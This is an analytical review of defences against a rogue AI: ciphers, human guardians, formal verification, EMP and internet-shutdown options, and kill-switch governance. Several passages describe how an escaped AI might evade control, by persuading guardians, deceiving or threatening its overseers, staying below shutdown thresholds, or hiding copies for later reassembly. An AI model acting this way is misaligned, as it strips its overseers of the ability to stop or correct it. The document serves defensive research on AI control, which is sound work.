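Agent foundations tries to describe an AI's mind mathematically, while hardening needs mathematics only for the things around the AI, such as ciphers, locks and the software that runs a power station. A cipher that nobody can break protects a message regardless of what the attacker wants or how it thinks, so defenders don't have to show that a neural network fits a theorem about agents. They still have to show that real people and machines use the cipher as the mathematics assumes, which is usually the harder part.

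### The limits hypothesis

In 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater proposed in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that people could build reliable defences on those limits. They call this a hypothesis and do not claim that perfect defence is possible. They would count a defence as successful if it made an attack slower, more expensive and more likely to attract attention.

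The limits are of three kinds. Some calculations take more steps than any computer could perform. No amount of thought can recover information that a signal does not contain. And moving matter takes energy, time and physical access.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater use the standard vocabulary of security engineering to describe how limits can become defences. A *primitive* is a basic building block that rests on mathematics or physics, such as the steel in a bank vault. A *protocol* is a set of rules for using primitives, for example that two employees must each enter a code. *Practices* keep the protocol usable by people, who forget codes and go on holiday. A *threat model* describes exactly what the attacker can do, say a burglar with a drill and one night to work. A vault that is secure under that threat model may still fail against a stronger attacker, such as an army.

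Engineers normally write threat models from experience, and nobody has experience of a superintelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore start with an attacker of modest ability, make it steadily more capable, and look at which defences still work.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. AIvan begins with abilities such as finding stored keys and ends by inventing new physics. Alice and Bob add defences as it improves:

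| Defence | What AIvan has to overcome | What remains exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the keys offline | Physical distance | Anyone who can reach the keys |
| Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals | The behaviour of electromagnetic waves | Anything that people carry in or out |
| Post-quantum ciphers, designed to resist quantum computers | A very long calculation | An undiscovered shortcut |
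| A one-time pad | Missing information | The pad itself, and Alice and Bob |

The one-time pad is the strongest cipher and one of the simplest. Alice and Bob share a secret list of random digits. Suppose the message is the digit 7 and the next digit on the list is 5. Alice adds them to get 12, drops the tens digit, and sends 2. Bob subtracts 5 from 2 and adds 10 to get 7.

AIvan sees only the 2. If the message was 0, the pad digit must have been 2. If the message was 1, the pad digit was 1, and so on, with exactly one pad digit for every possible message. All ten pad digits are equally likely, so for any message m:

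P(AIvan sees 2 | message is m) = 1/10

The probability is the same for every m, so by Bayes' rule AIvan learns nothing about m from the 2. If it thought beforehand that there was a 60% chance that m was 7, it still thinks so afterwards. The same goes for longer messages. An intercepted four-letter word could equally well be OPEN or SHUT. A faster computer doesn't help, because trying every possible pad produces every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which is real.

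Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that a one-time pad keeps messages perfectly secret. He also proved that no cipher can do this unless it has at least as many possible keys as possible messages. The pad must be truly random, as long as everything Alice ever sends, and never used twice. If she uses the same pad digit for two messages, AIvan can subtract one intercepted digit from the other, which cancels out the pad and leaves the difference between the two message digits.

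So the cipher means Alice and Bob have to protect a pad instead of a message. They have to meet, or trust a courier, and then guard their copies. AIvan can still see when they communicate and how much they write, and it can cut the line. It can also alter a message without reading it, because adding 1 to a digit in transit adds 1 to whatever Bob decodes. (A separate one-time authentication code can make undetected tampering as unlikely as Alice and Bob wish, though this requires more shared random digits.) And it can read the message on Alice's computer before she encrypts it, or talk Bob into revealing it.

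New physics would not help AIvan decode the 2, because the proof uses only probability, but it might help AIvan read the pad through a wall. The last defence in the example is therefore absolute against decoding, but against other attacks it is no better than the locks and people around it.

### How firm the limits are

Most of the world's encryption rests on limits of computation, which are less certain. For a modern cipher with a 256-bit key, a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all. A quantum computer could find the key in roughly the square root of that number of steps, which would still take about 10 trillion years at the same speed. No plausible improvement in hardware would make either search practical. But these figures assume that the attacker has to guess the key, and nobody has proved that there is no faster method.

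The danger is greatest for public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret while others listen. It needs a mathematical operation that is easy to do and hard to undo, with enough structure for both sides to use it. Only a few candidates are known, and AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes how some of them have fared. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could break RSA, the best-known scheme. In 2022 researchers using an ordinary PC took an hour to break SIKE, a proposed replacement that had passed early tests by the US standards agency NIST. McEliece had a record of nearly 50 years when, in August 2026, an attack devised with AI assistance appeared to bring the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security threshold. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has found new attacks on another post-quantum scheme and on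 a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key.

Complexity theorists call a world where public-key encryption is possible "Cryptomania". In "Minicrypt" it isn't possible, but ciphers with a shared key still work, and so do digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Most experts believe we live in one of these two worlds, because so many different functions seem hard to reverse that it would be surprising if all of them had shortcuts. Systems can be hardened for Minicrypt, but they would be less convenient because people would have to collect keys in person or on something like a SIM card. AI Frontiers recommends building a system for distributing keys this way before anyone needs it.

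*10 quick takes about AGI* objects that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer here. The theory's results mostly concern methods that solve every case of a problem, and an AI only has to solve the case in front of it. This objection is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence couldn't plan a delivery route because the general problem is hard. It is less damaging to cryptography, because cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, although they haven't proved that any problem meets that standard.

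Limits also constrain the defenders. No program can always decide correctly whether any given program will do harm, so there can be no universal filter for dangerous AI. If such a checker existed, it could be used to tell whether any calculation ever finishes, by having it check a program that does harm only after that calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation. But defenders, too, can avoid the general case, by running critical equipment only on simple software whose behaviour they can prove.

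### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher bases the plan to turn "impossible" scenarios into "extremely costly" ones on the RAND hypothesis. The plan involves listing the scenarios in which containment would be impossible and removing whatever makes it so. The list has to assume that an AI has already escaped, since the plan is meant to keep containment possible after an escape.

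Autonomous robots, for example, could be built to stop unless they received a fresh cryptographic authorisation from equipment that people control. The check would sit in the hardware or firmware, where ordinary software could not override it. If each authorisation lasted 24 hours, people could stop every such robot within a day by not renewing it, without having to find, reach or outfight the robots. The scheme needs only digital signatures, so it would still work if public-key encryption were broken.

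The other example is electricity. All large power stations and distribution systems would keep a means of rapid shutdown that people operate physically and that no cyberattack alone could bypass. Restarting would require two people, each proving their identity in person. A switch with no motor and no network connection illustrates the idea: software can't close it, however good the software is. (Who may lawfully order such a shutdown is a separate question.)

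Both measures also create hazards. A robot that stops without permission also stops when the network fails, perhaps in the middle of a rescue. A hostile government or a criminal could attack the authorisation service to halt a country's machines. A longer authorisation makes these stoppages less likely but gives a rogue AI more time. Choosing between an hour and a month therefore means deciding how much harm to accept in ordinary worlds.

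Suppose, for illustration, that loss of control has a 2% chance and that half of the cases are impossible to reverse. If hardening moves a tenth of those into the "extremely costly" group, and the response then succeeds half the time, hardening adds 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points, to the chance of regaining control. It adds nothing without a workable plan to cut the AI off, because the robots stop only if someone decides to withhold the authorisation.

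Gruetzemacher sees deterrence as a further benefit, since an AI considering a takeover would need a more complicated plan with more ways to fail. That would work on an AI that loses little by waiting, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that one expecting its developers to replace it soon may take the risk anyway.

The two examples explicitly assume that systems which are secure today would also resist a superintelligence, and cite the RAND work for this, so they should not count as independent support for the assumption. They do show what would follow if it were true, and they are specific enough for engineers to criticise.

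### Guardians

A superintelligence that can't break through a system's defenses may persuade someone to let it out. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky played a text game in which he acted as a confined AI trying to persuade another person to release it. He won often, but not always. Many people took this as proof that confinement was hopeless. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue instead that because persuasion is uncertain, an AI that has to rely on it may fail, and may give itself away by trying. They suggest requiring several people to approve anything dangerous.

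The odds are encouraging for a single site. Suppose an AI must persuade all five of a site's guardians and has a 0.3 probability of persuading each one (these figures are illustrative). If the guardians are independent, the chance that all five give in is 0.3^5 = 0.0024, or about 1 in 400.

But the world has many sites. If an AI makes one attempt at each of 1,000 such sites, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0024)^1000, or about 91%. With ten guardians per site instead of five, that chance falls to about 0.6%.

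The 0.24% figure assumes that the guardians give in independently of one another. But they may share a boss, a training course, a news source or an AI assistant, and one forged order might convince them all. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a lie good enough to fool everyone at a site, and each guardian's overall chance of giving in is still 0.3. The chance of losing the site rises to about 1.2%. If the chance of such a lie is 10%, the chance of losing the site is about 10%, some 40 times the original figure. Adding guardians then hardly helps, because they would believe the same lie. It would be better to choose people with different employers and sources of information, and to have at least one of them check the order in person.

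If failures are perfectly correlated across all 1,000 sites, the chance that at least one fails drops from 91% to 0.24%, but any failure means that every site fails. That is preferable where a single failure would be a catastrophe, as with dangerous pathogens, but not for power stations, where losing two or three out of 1,000 matters much less than losing them all.

The calculation also leaves out detection. Suppose the AI approaches guardians one at a time and gives up on a site at the first refusal, and half of the guardians who refuse report it. The AI then has only about a 0.5% chance of winning a site before someone reports it. If the report puts every other site on alert, the 91% is far too pessimistic. If the AI approaches all 1,000 sites in the same hour, the report comes too late and the 91% stands. The guardian rule therefore depends on how quickly the AI can approach the sites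 and whether someone can warn the others in time.

Requiring everybody's consent can prevent action in an emergency. If each of five guardians can be reached with probability 0.9, all five are available only 59% of the time. *Secret sharing* can protect a code so that any three of the five can recover it. A computer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the secret number, and gives each person one other point on the curve. Three people can work out the secret because three points determine a parabola. Two people learn nothing, because for every possible secret there is a parabola that fits their two points. If the arithmetic is done in a suitable finite number system, this secrecy is as absolute as that of the one-time pad. AI Frontiers proposes a three-out-of-five scheme to stop any one company or government from reading everyone's messages.

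At least three of the five guardians are available 99% of the time. But the chance that an AI persuades three or more of them is 16%, about 67 times the chance that it persuades all five. A shutdown switch should therefore require fewer guardians to agree than a pathogen store does, because people want the switch to work when half the staff are missing but want the store to stay shut in that case.

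Nobody knows the true value of the 0.3. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives one reason to think it can't be 1. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow until prediction fails, and if whole brains do the same, no intelligence could predict exactly what a person will do. But the essay leaves open whether whole brains are chaotic, and a good salesman can persuade people without predicting exactly what they will do. Experiments with today's models could measure how often groups of guardians give in and whether they fail together, which would give a lower bound on the estimate for a stronger AI.

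### Machine-checked proofs

Guardians don't protect against an attacker who can bypass them through a software flaw. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has some property, with a computer checking every step. The proof covers every input within its stated scope, while testing covers only a sample.

The classic example is seL4, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, about 435 lines of code per person per year, a program of a million lines would have taken 2,300 person-years, which explains why hardly anyone used formal verification.

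Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this, because a model can try again when its proof fails the checker. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately.

The change came within a year. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with random inputs to find crashes. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, though the seL4 proof established much more about each line of code. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

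According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 test programs that call parts of the libraries. Each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them. But a library can run without crashing and still accept a forged signature or send a password to the wrong person, and code outside the tested parts could also be faulty.

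The proofs also apply to a model of a computer that has a RISC-V processor and runs Linux. They cover compiled code, the instructions that the processor actually carries out, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. But most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, which run different instructions. The model also leaves out faulty chips, stolen keys and employees who let an attacker in, and a superintelligence would look for such gaps.

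Still, this is the best evidence in favour of hardening. It shows that a defence far too expensive in 2025 can quickly become affordable, and that AI can do the work without people having to trust it. Program size remains a constraint. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified version, and using other measures where organisations need protection sooner.

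### Routes that nobody has listed

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made a related case for defence in reply to the AI 2027 scenario. He accepted most of the scenario but argued that attacks using biotechnology, hacking or persuasion would each be far from certain to work if people prepared for them. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Demski answered that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people had thought of.

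This objection is strongest against defences designed for one particular attack. A physical or mathematical limit covers a whole class of attacks, including unknown ones. For example, a one-time pad defeats every method of decoding an intercepted message. But nobody has a limit that covers every way to harm people. The atomic bomb was physically possible in 1930, but a defence planner then would not have listed it as a threat. Gruetzemacher's programme needs an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, and there is no way to test whether such a list is complete. Gruetzemacher proposes asking large numbers of experts and continuing to update the answers, which should catch the obvious omissions.

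Even the familiar defences have failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, a piece of malware discovered in 2010, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann) adds that less skilled attackers later reused its methods. In *AI Security Policy*, ekr (2026) judges that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. Proponents of the limits hypothesis can reply that most failures so far came from poor practices around sound primitives. That is probably right, but the defences only work if people follow good practices routinely, even in a badly funded water plant.

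### Years of work, in every country

Peterson and colleagues argue that most of the techniques for building secure computers have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and devices it has been given access to. The obstacle to adopting these techniques is the trillions of dollars' worth of existing software built on less secure designs. The researchers suggest building up secure systems alongside the old ones until they can take over, as personal computers once took over from mainframes.

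They doubt that a crisis would speed this up. After a serious breach, they expect organisations to put more effort into their existing methods, because those count as best practice and the better ones look experimental. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* similarly concludes that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it.

In NIST's experience, a new cryptographic algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to spread. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, general hardening will be nowhere near complete. AI has already sped up the writing of proofs and could help engineers redesign control systems, but it can't as easily replace the controllers in thousands of substations or persuade a utility to pay for them. With only a year or two of warning, hardening is a realistic bet only for a short list of systems, such as emergency power controls and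 the equipment that makes dangerous pathogens.

Gruetzemacher also concedes that many of these measures may do little unless countries adopt them worldwide. Governments can still start protecting their power grids on their own, since a country keeps most of the benefit even if its neighbours do nothing, and gains protection against ordinary sabotage too. Requiring authorisation for robots would prevent the scenario it is meant for only under an agreement that covers nearly every manufacturer, because a rogue AI could use unlocked robots from a country that never joined or build its own in a factory there. Rules on laboratory equipment have the same weakness, and Gruetzemacher expects regulation of this kind to be politically harder than security engineering.

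## Engineering estimates: global measures of last resort

Hardening has to be in place before an AI escapes. If an AI escapes first and copies itself around the world, a government may want to know whether it can switch everything off. In the desk study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, one of the two RAND researchers behind the limits hypothesis, estimated how large each measure would have to be and what would have to be true for it to succeed.

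The study covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. It assumes that the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and that officials already believe it is about to cause a catastrophe. It leaves out local steps, such as cutting power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter the AI or bargain with it. It also leaves out missile strikes and microwave weapons, which looked too hard to scale up worldwide. The three remaining options are an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and other AI systems built to fight the rogue one.

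### A pulse from space

When a nuclear weapon explodes above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons loose from the air below, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. The moving electrons give off a burst of radio energy that reaches everywhere within line of sight in a few thousandths of a second. Any wire acts as an aerial, so at the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long picks up 500 volts. Modern electronics typically run on a few volts.

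The pulse contains little energy. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) calculates that the pulse in one example would carry as much energy as a typical American home uses in 53 days, spread over about 3 million square kilometres. It does damage because it arrives almost instantly and can cause a short circuit that lets a device's own power supply destroy the device. Long cables collect more of the energy than short ones. A slower part of the pulse also drives currents through transmission lines and can make the grid's voltage collapse.

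Vermeer concludes that a pulse would be a workable weapon against a rogue AI only under four assumptions:

1. The pulse damages enough of the electronics that the AI depends on.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
3. The damage hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

The number of weapons needed depends on how quickly the field weakens away from the centre. In Savage and colleagues' example, the field averages only 12% of its peak over the whole exposed area. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces more than 75% of the peak field over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about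 150. Vermeer calls the second figure an extreme example, and an attack on one country's data centres would need far fewer. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time, because the air takes an unknown period to recover after each one.

These figures depend on the field strength assumed to cause damage. If the weak field near the edge of the exposed area were enough, each detonation would cover about 30 times as much ground and the totals would shrink accordingly. If even the peak field could not reach computers inside a data centre, no number of detonations would be enough. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the centimetre of wire inside would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out what would happen in real conditions without setting off a real pulse.

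Laboratory tests have narrowed the uncertainty only a little. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, spent three years on the question with 63 American utilities. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, reported that equipment withstood the radiated pulse better than expected but failed at lower voltages than expected when the surge came through its cables. EPRI thought a regional voltage collapse was possible but widespread damage to large transformers was unlikely. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, EPRI's findings do not support fears of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years.

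Other specialists disagree. Replying in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), participants in an electromagnetic defence task force praised EPRI's equipment tests but warned that its methods and conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection. EPRI also studied only the transmission system, whereas a real pulse "would hit everything", Horton said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. Even good test results may not carry over from one machine to the next. Researchers at Sandia, an American national laboratory, told Sandia Lab News that devices of the same type can fail in different ways.

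Neither side's view in this dispute strengthens the case for using a pulse. If EPRI is right, the weapon is less destructive than people feared, and so less likely to stop an AI. If its critics are right, the weapon is more powerful, but much of the extra damage falls on the grid that hospitals and water pumps need. Large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded targets. The first and third assumptions are therefore in tension, and an AI that survived on shielded robots or backup copies would face people who had just destroyed their own communications.

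Officials would also have to be fairly sure that the emergency was real. Suppose, for illustration, that a pulse would raise humanity's chance of survival from 20% to 30% if the threat is genuine, but lower it from 99% to 90% if the alarm is false. The pulse is then worth using only if officials are at least 47% sure the threat is genuine. Much of the harm from acting on a false alarm comes from the risk of nuclear retaliation, because dozens of nuclear explosions over other countries would look like the start of a war. Vermeer thinks all four assumptions are extremely unlikely to hold at once, especially for a worldwide attack.

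Past desk estimates of the pulse itself were badly wrong. In 1957 the physicist Hans Bethe calculated a field far below the true one, using a model that left out how the electrons' paths bend. In 1962 high-altitude tests drove some instruments off the scale, and one American test had electrical effects in Hawaii, 1,400 km away. Physicists worked out the correct mechanism soon afterwards, and their theory fits the surviving measurements well. They can now predict the pulse much better than its effects on a modern city.

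### Switching off the internet

A global internet shutdown is less likely to start a nuclear war and could in principle stop an AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer looked for weak points in the internet's routing, naming system and physical connections.

The internet consists of about 200,000 networks that exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If the large companies that form its backbone all withdrew their lists at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a definitive list of these companies, most are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might detect the withdrawals and reverse them automatically. A capable AI might also arrange its own routes through smaller networks.

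The domain name system translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is the part Washington could most easily influence. However, the servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses would not need to look them up.

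The internet's physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points, where companies connect their networks, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of intercontinental traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but it would not disconnect the world, because satellites, domestic lines and private links would remain. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole network in any useful amount of time.

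Redundancy is hard to overcome because defenders have to find and cut every route between two copies of an AI, while the AI needs only one. If defenders have an independent 90% chance of cutting each route, their chance of cutting them all is 35% with ten routes and about 1 in 38,000 with 100.

Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, although the AI would probably keep spreading. How much a partial shutdown would help depends on what the AI is sending. If the AI's files take up one terabyte, copying them takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second and about three months over one a thousand times slower. But a 1,000-byte instruction takes less than a hundredth of a second even over the slower connection. A partial shutdown could therefore greatly slow the AI's spread over long distances while hardly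 affecting its ability to coordinate its existing copies.

Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues (2017), in *Internet Kill Switches Demystified*, list Egypt, Libya, Syria and Iraq as governments that cut their own countries off from the internet through their control of state-run providers. They also found that newer security systems would make it easier to shut down another country's internet. These systems sign routing and naming data with cryptographic keys, and a few central organisations hold the most important keys. Networks have been slow to adopt these systems, so this is not yet a practical way to stop an AI. If adoption grows, a hostile government or the AI itself could exploit the same weakness.

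A shutdown would also have to last. To restore service, emergency procedures for the naming system aim to publish a replacement for a compromised master key within 48 hours. That leaves very little time to find every copy of an AI, particularly when the searchers can't use the internet either. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its files among ordinary people's devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news and reassemble it when there are reports that the emergency is ending. Leaving the networks off indefinitely, or replacing the hardware, would deal with this, but would do enormous harm to a society that depends on the internet for payments, industrial control and public safety.

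### AI against AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool that might fight a rogue AI on the computers it has taken over. "Digital vermin", an idea from the RAND researcher Edward Geist, would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, evolve to suit each one, and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

Both would need to be expert at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks that is a reasonable assumption, since a world with such a rogue AI would already have AI with those skills. The vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them, which is harder. Ideally, they would have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

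A hunter/killer AI has to beat a rogue AI that follows no rules, while staying under human control itself. Vermeer suspects that these two requirements may be incompatible. The hunter/killer AI could have whole data centres at its disposal, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power one machine at a time. That could make up for the restrictions on the hunter/killer AI, if more computing power reliably means more ability.

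Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but also as highly speculative, since no design exists. They could easily create a second loss of control, because a program that spreads by itself, changes its own code and has no working off switch would already be nearly out of control. Releasing it in response to a false alarm might start the kind of disaster it was meant to end.

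Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly for cleanup, because they can't cut an AI off from power or networks as quickly as a shutdown can. Vermeer suggests using them first, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and keeping the pulse in reserve. The order matters because the measures can interfere with one another. A hunter/killer AI can't easily reach infected machines once the network is down, and a pulse might destroy its data centres.

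### An opponent that adapts

Estimates like these are useful for judging the scale of a problem. Vermeer's count of detonations could be off by a factor of several, and a worldwide pulse would still require a large nuclear operation rather than a single detonation. The estimates also show which assumptions a plan depends on. For instance, closing the root servers will not stop an AI that can work without domain names, however well the operation is carried out.

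The estimates are much less informative about how an intelligent opponent would respond. The area a pulse covers and the number of undersea cables stay the same whatever the AI does, but the AI could move to a shielded building, store copies offline or set up new routes in advance. It could also learn about these measures by reading Vermeer's paper. As with any partial trial, the discouraging results are therefore more reliable than encouraging ones would be.

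Some of the pessimism rests on Vermeer's untested assumption that a sufficiently clever AI would find a way round the missing routes or names. A weaker one might not. Researchers can partly test this today, unlike the effects of a nuclear pulse. They could put AI agents on an isolated network, remove its naming system or most of its connections, and see how well the agents coordinate. If current agents coped easily, that would rule out a shutdown of this kind against stronger ones, whereas failure would show only that the measure might work for now.

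### Whether weak remedies favour prevention

Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread around the world, so researchers should look for better ones. Governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because a country acting alone at short notice will probably fail. Preventing the disaster is all the more important because there may be no effective way to respond to it.

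The last conclusion is correct, within limits. If the chance of a worldwide loss of control is, for illustration, 2% and no remedy exists, a programme that prevents half of such incidents lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. If a remedy works half the time, the same programme lowers it by only 0.5 points. Prevention is therefore worth twice as much without the remedy.

But this doesn't mean that money should move from response to prevention. In the same example, a new remedy that works 10% of the time lowers the chance of disaster by 0.2 points, as much as preventing a tenth of the incidents. The better investment is whichever costs less, and Vermeer did not compare the costs or evaluate any method of prevention. The comparison is also harder to apply to a tail bet, since these measures are meant for worlds in which prevention has already failed, perhaps because nobody saw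 the danger coming.

The study also considers only a late stage, when the AI is already almost everywhere, and only actions that one country can take on its own. Its poor results therefore give little evidence about whether an AI could be stopped in its first hours, while it still depends on a few identifiable data centres. Gruetzemacher starts from much the same last-resort options and argues for more work on response and resilience alongside prevention.

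Planning ahead could change some of these estimates. Agreements with Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan would cover the remaining root-server operators, and an understanding among nuclear powers might make retaliation less likely. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of preparation, and participants in the simulated crises in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also wanted a response plan in place beforehand. Vermeer co-authored the second report, so it is not fully independent support. Engineers could also rebuild the main exchange points so that operators could disconnect them quickly, which Vermeer says would take a major restructuring of the internet. That would make a shutdown more credible, but it would also give attackers a new target even when there is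 no rogue AI to stop.

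## Legal analysis: emergency shutdown powers and automatic triggers

The global measures in Vermeer's study are for an AI that has already spread around the world. An AI that still runs in a known building is far easier to stop. Vermeer told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial", because someone only has to unplug a cable. But that person usually works for a private company and will want to know who is giving the order, whether it is lawful and who pays if the alarm is false.

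Those things are hard to settle during a crisis. An engineer might notice strange network traffic from an AI agent at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. It could be a break-in or a harmless bug. The engineer calls a manager, the manager calls a lawyer, and the lawyer asks for more evidence. Each of them is acting sensibly, but the process takes hours. A shutdown would cost the company money immediately, and if it worked, nobody could prove it had been necessary. Vermeer thinks companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is easy.

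The AI may also interfere with the decision. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists four ways the milder responses could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act or unable to, the AI may have turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. All four would be unlikely to happen at once in an ordinary accident, but a capable AI could bring them about by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, and it would have good reason to try.

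A pre-committed mechanism lets people make the hard decisions while they still have time to argue. Rival companies may also accept a rule more easily while none of them knows whose model it will stop first. But a fixed rule covers only the situations its drafters imagined, and an AI that reads the rule could find ways to avoid triggering it.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control from the adversarial kind, in which an AI deliberately works against people. In an accident, thousands of agents might react to one another faster than anyone can follow, even though none is trying to escape. A circuit-breaker suits this case well because cutting the connections between the agents ends the problem and gives people time to investigate.

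Gruetzemacher recommends escalating measures against an adversary. Officials would start by monitoring closely or isolating one system, then shut down networks and data centres, and cut power on a large scale only as a last resort. Each successive step needs authorisation from more senior people and stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The idea comes from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, but here the steps serve mainly to keep the response proportionate.

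Circuit-breakers face less political resistance because other industries already use them. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. Power grids disconnect equipment automatically when the current's frequency strays too far from its normal level. In a nuclear reactor, an emergency shutdown, or SCRAM, inserts control rods that stop the chain reaction within seconds.

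Stock-market circuit-breakers and reactor shutdown systems have advantages that an AI circuit-breaker would lack. An exchange has the price of every share, and a reactor has sensors for temperature and pressure, but nobody has a comparable way to measure loss of control over an AI. The exchange also runs the market it halts, whereas an AI may have copies on machines its operator doesn't control. Unlike a market, an AI that knew the shutdown threshold might deliberately stay just below it, or set off false alarms until the operators disabled the breaker.

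Even a successful shutdown may not end the danger. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three melted down because their fuel was still hot and the cooling failed. A contained AI could likewise start running again when people restore the network. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and building circuit-breakers so that tampering with one leaves the AI disconnected.

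Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, described to Hall a system in which each chip in a data centre would stop unless it received a fresh message from the authorities every minute. An AI could not escape a shutdown just by delaying the people who might order one, because it would have to keep the signal going. Outsiders could also stop the machines by blocking the signal, as they could with Gruetzemacher's authorisation scheme for robots.

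### Six rungs and the people who control them

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder. The upper rungs are the mildest, and cutting the power is at the bottom because it is the least precise and the most expensive:

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
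| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is enough |
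| 6 | Disconnect it from the power grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts kill switches by "intervention level", from chips and buildings to software and networks. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch, who may not be involved in developing the AI. They can act narrowly or broadly at every level. For example, someone controlling a network could block one address or many, and someone controlling a data centre could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

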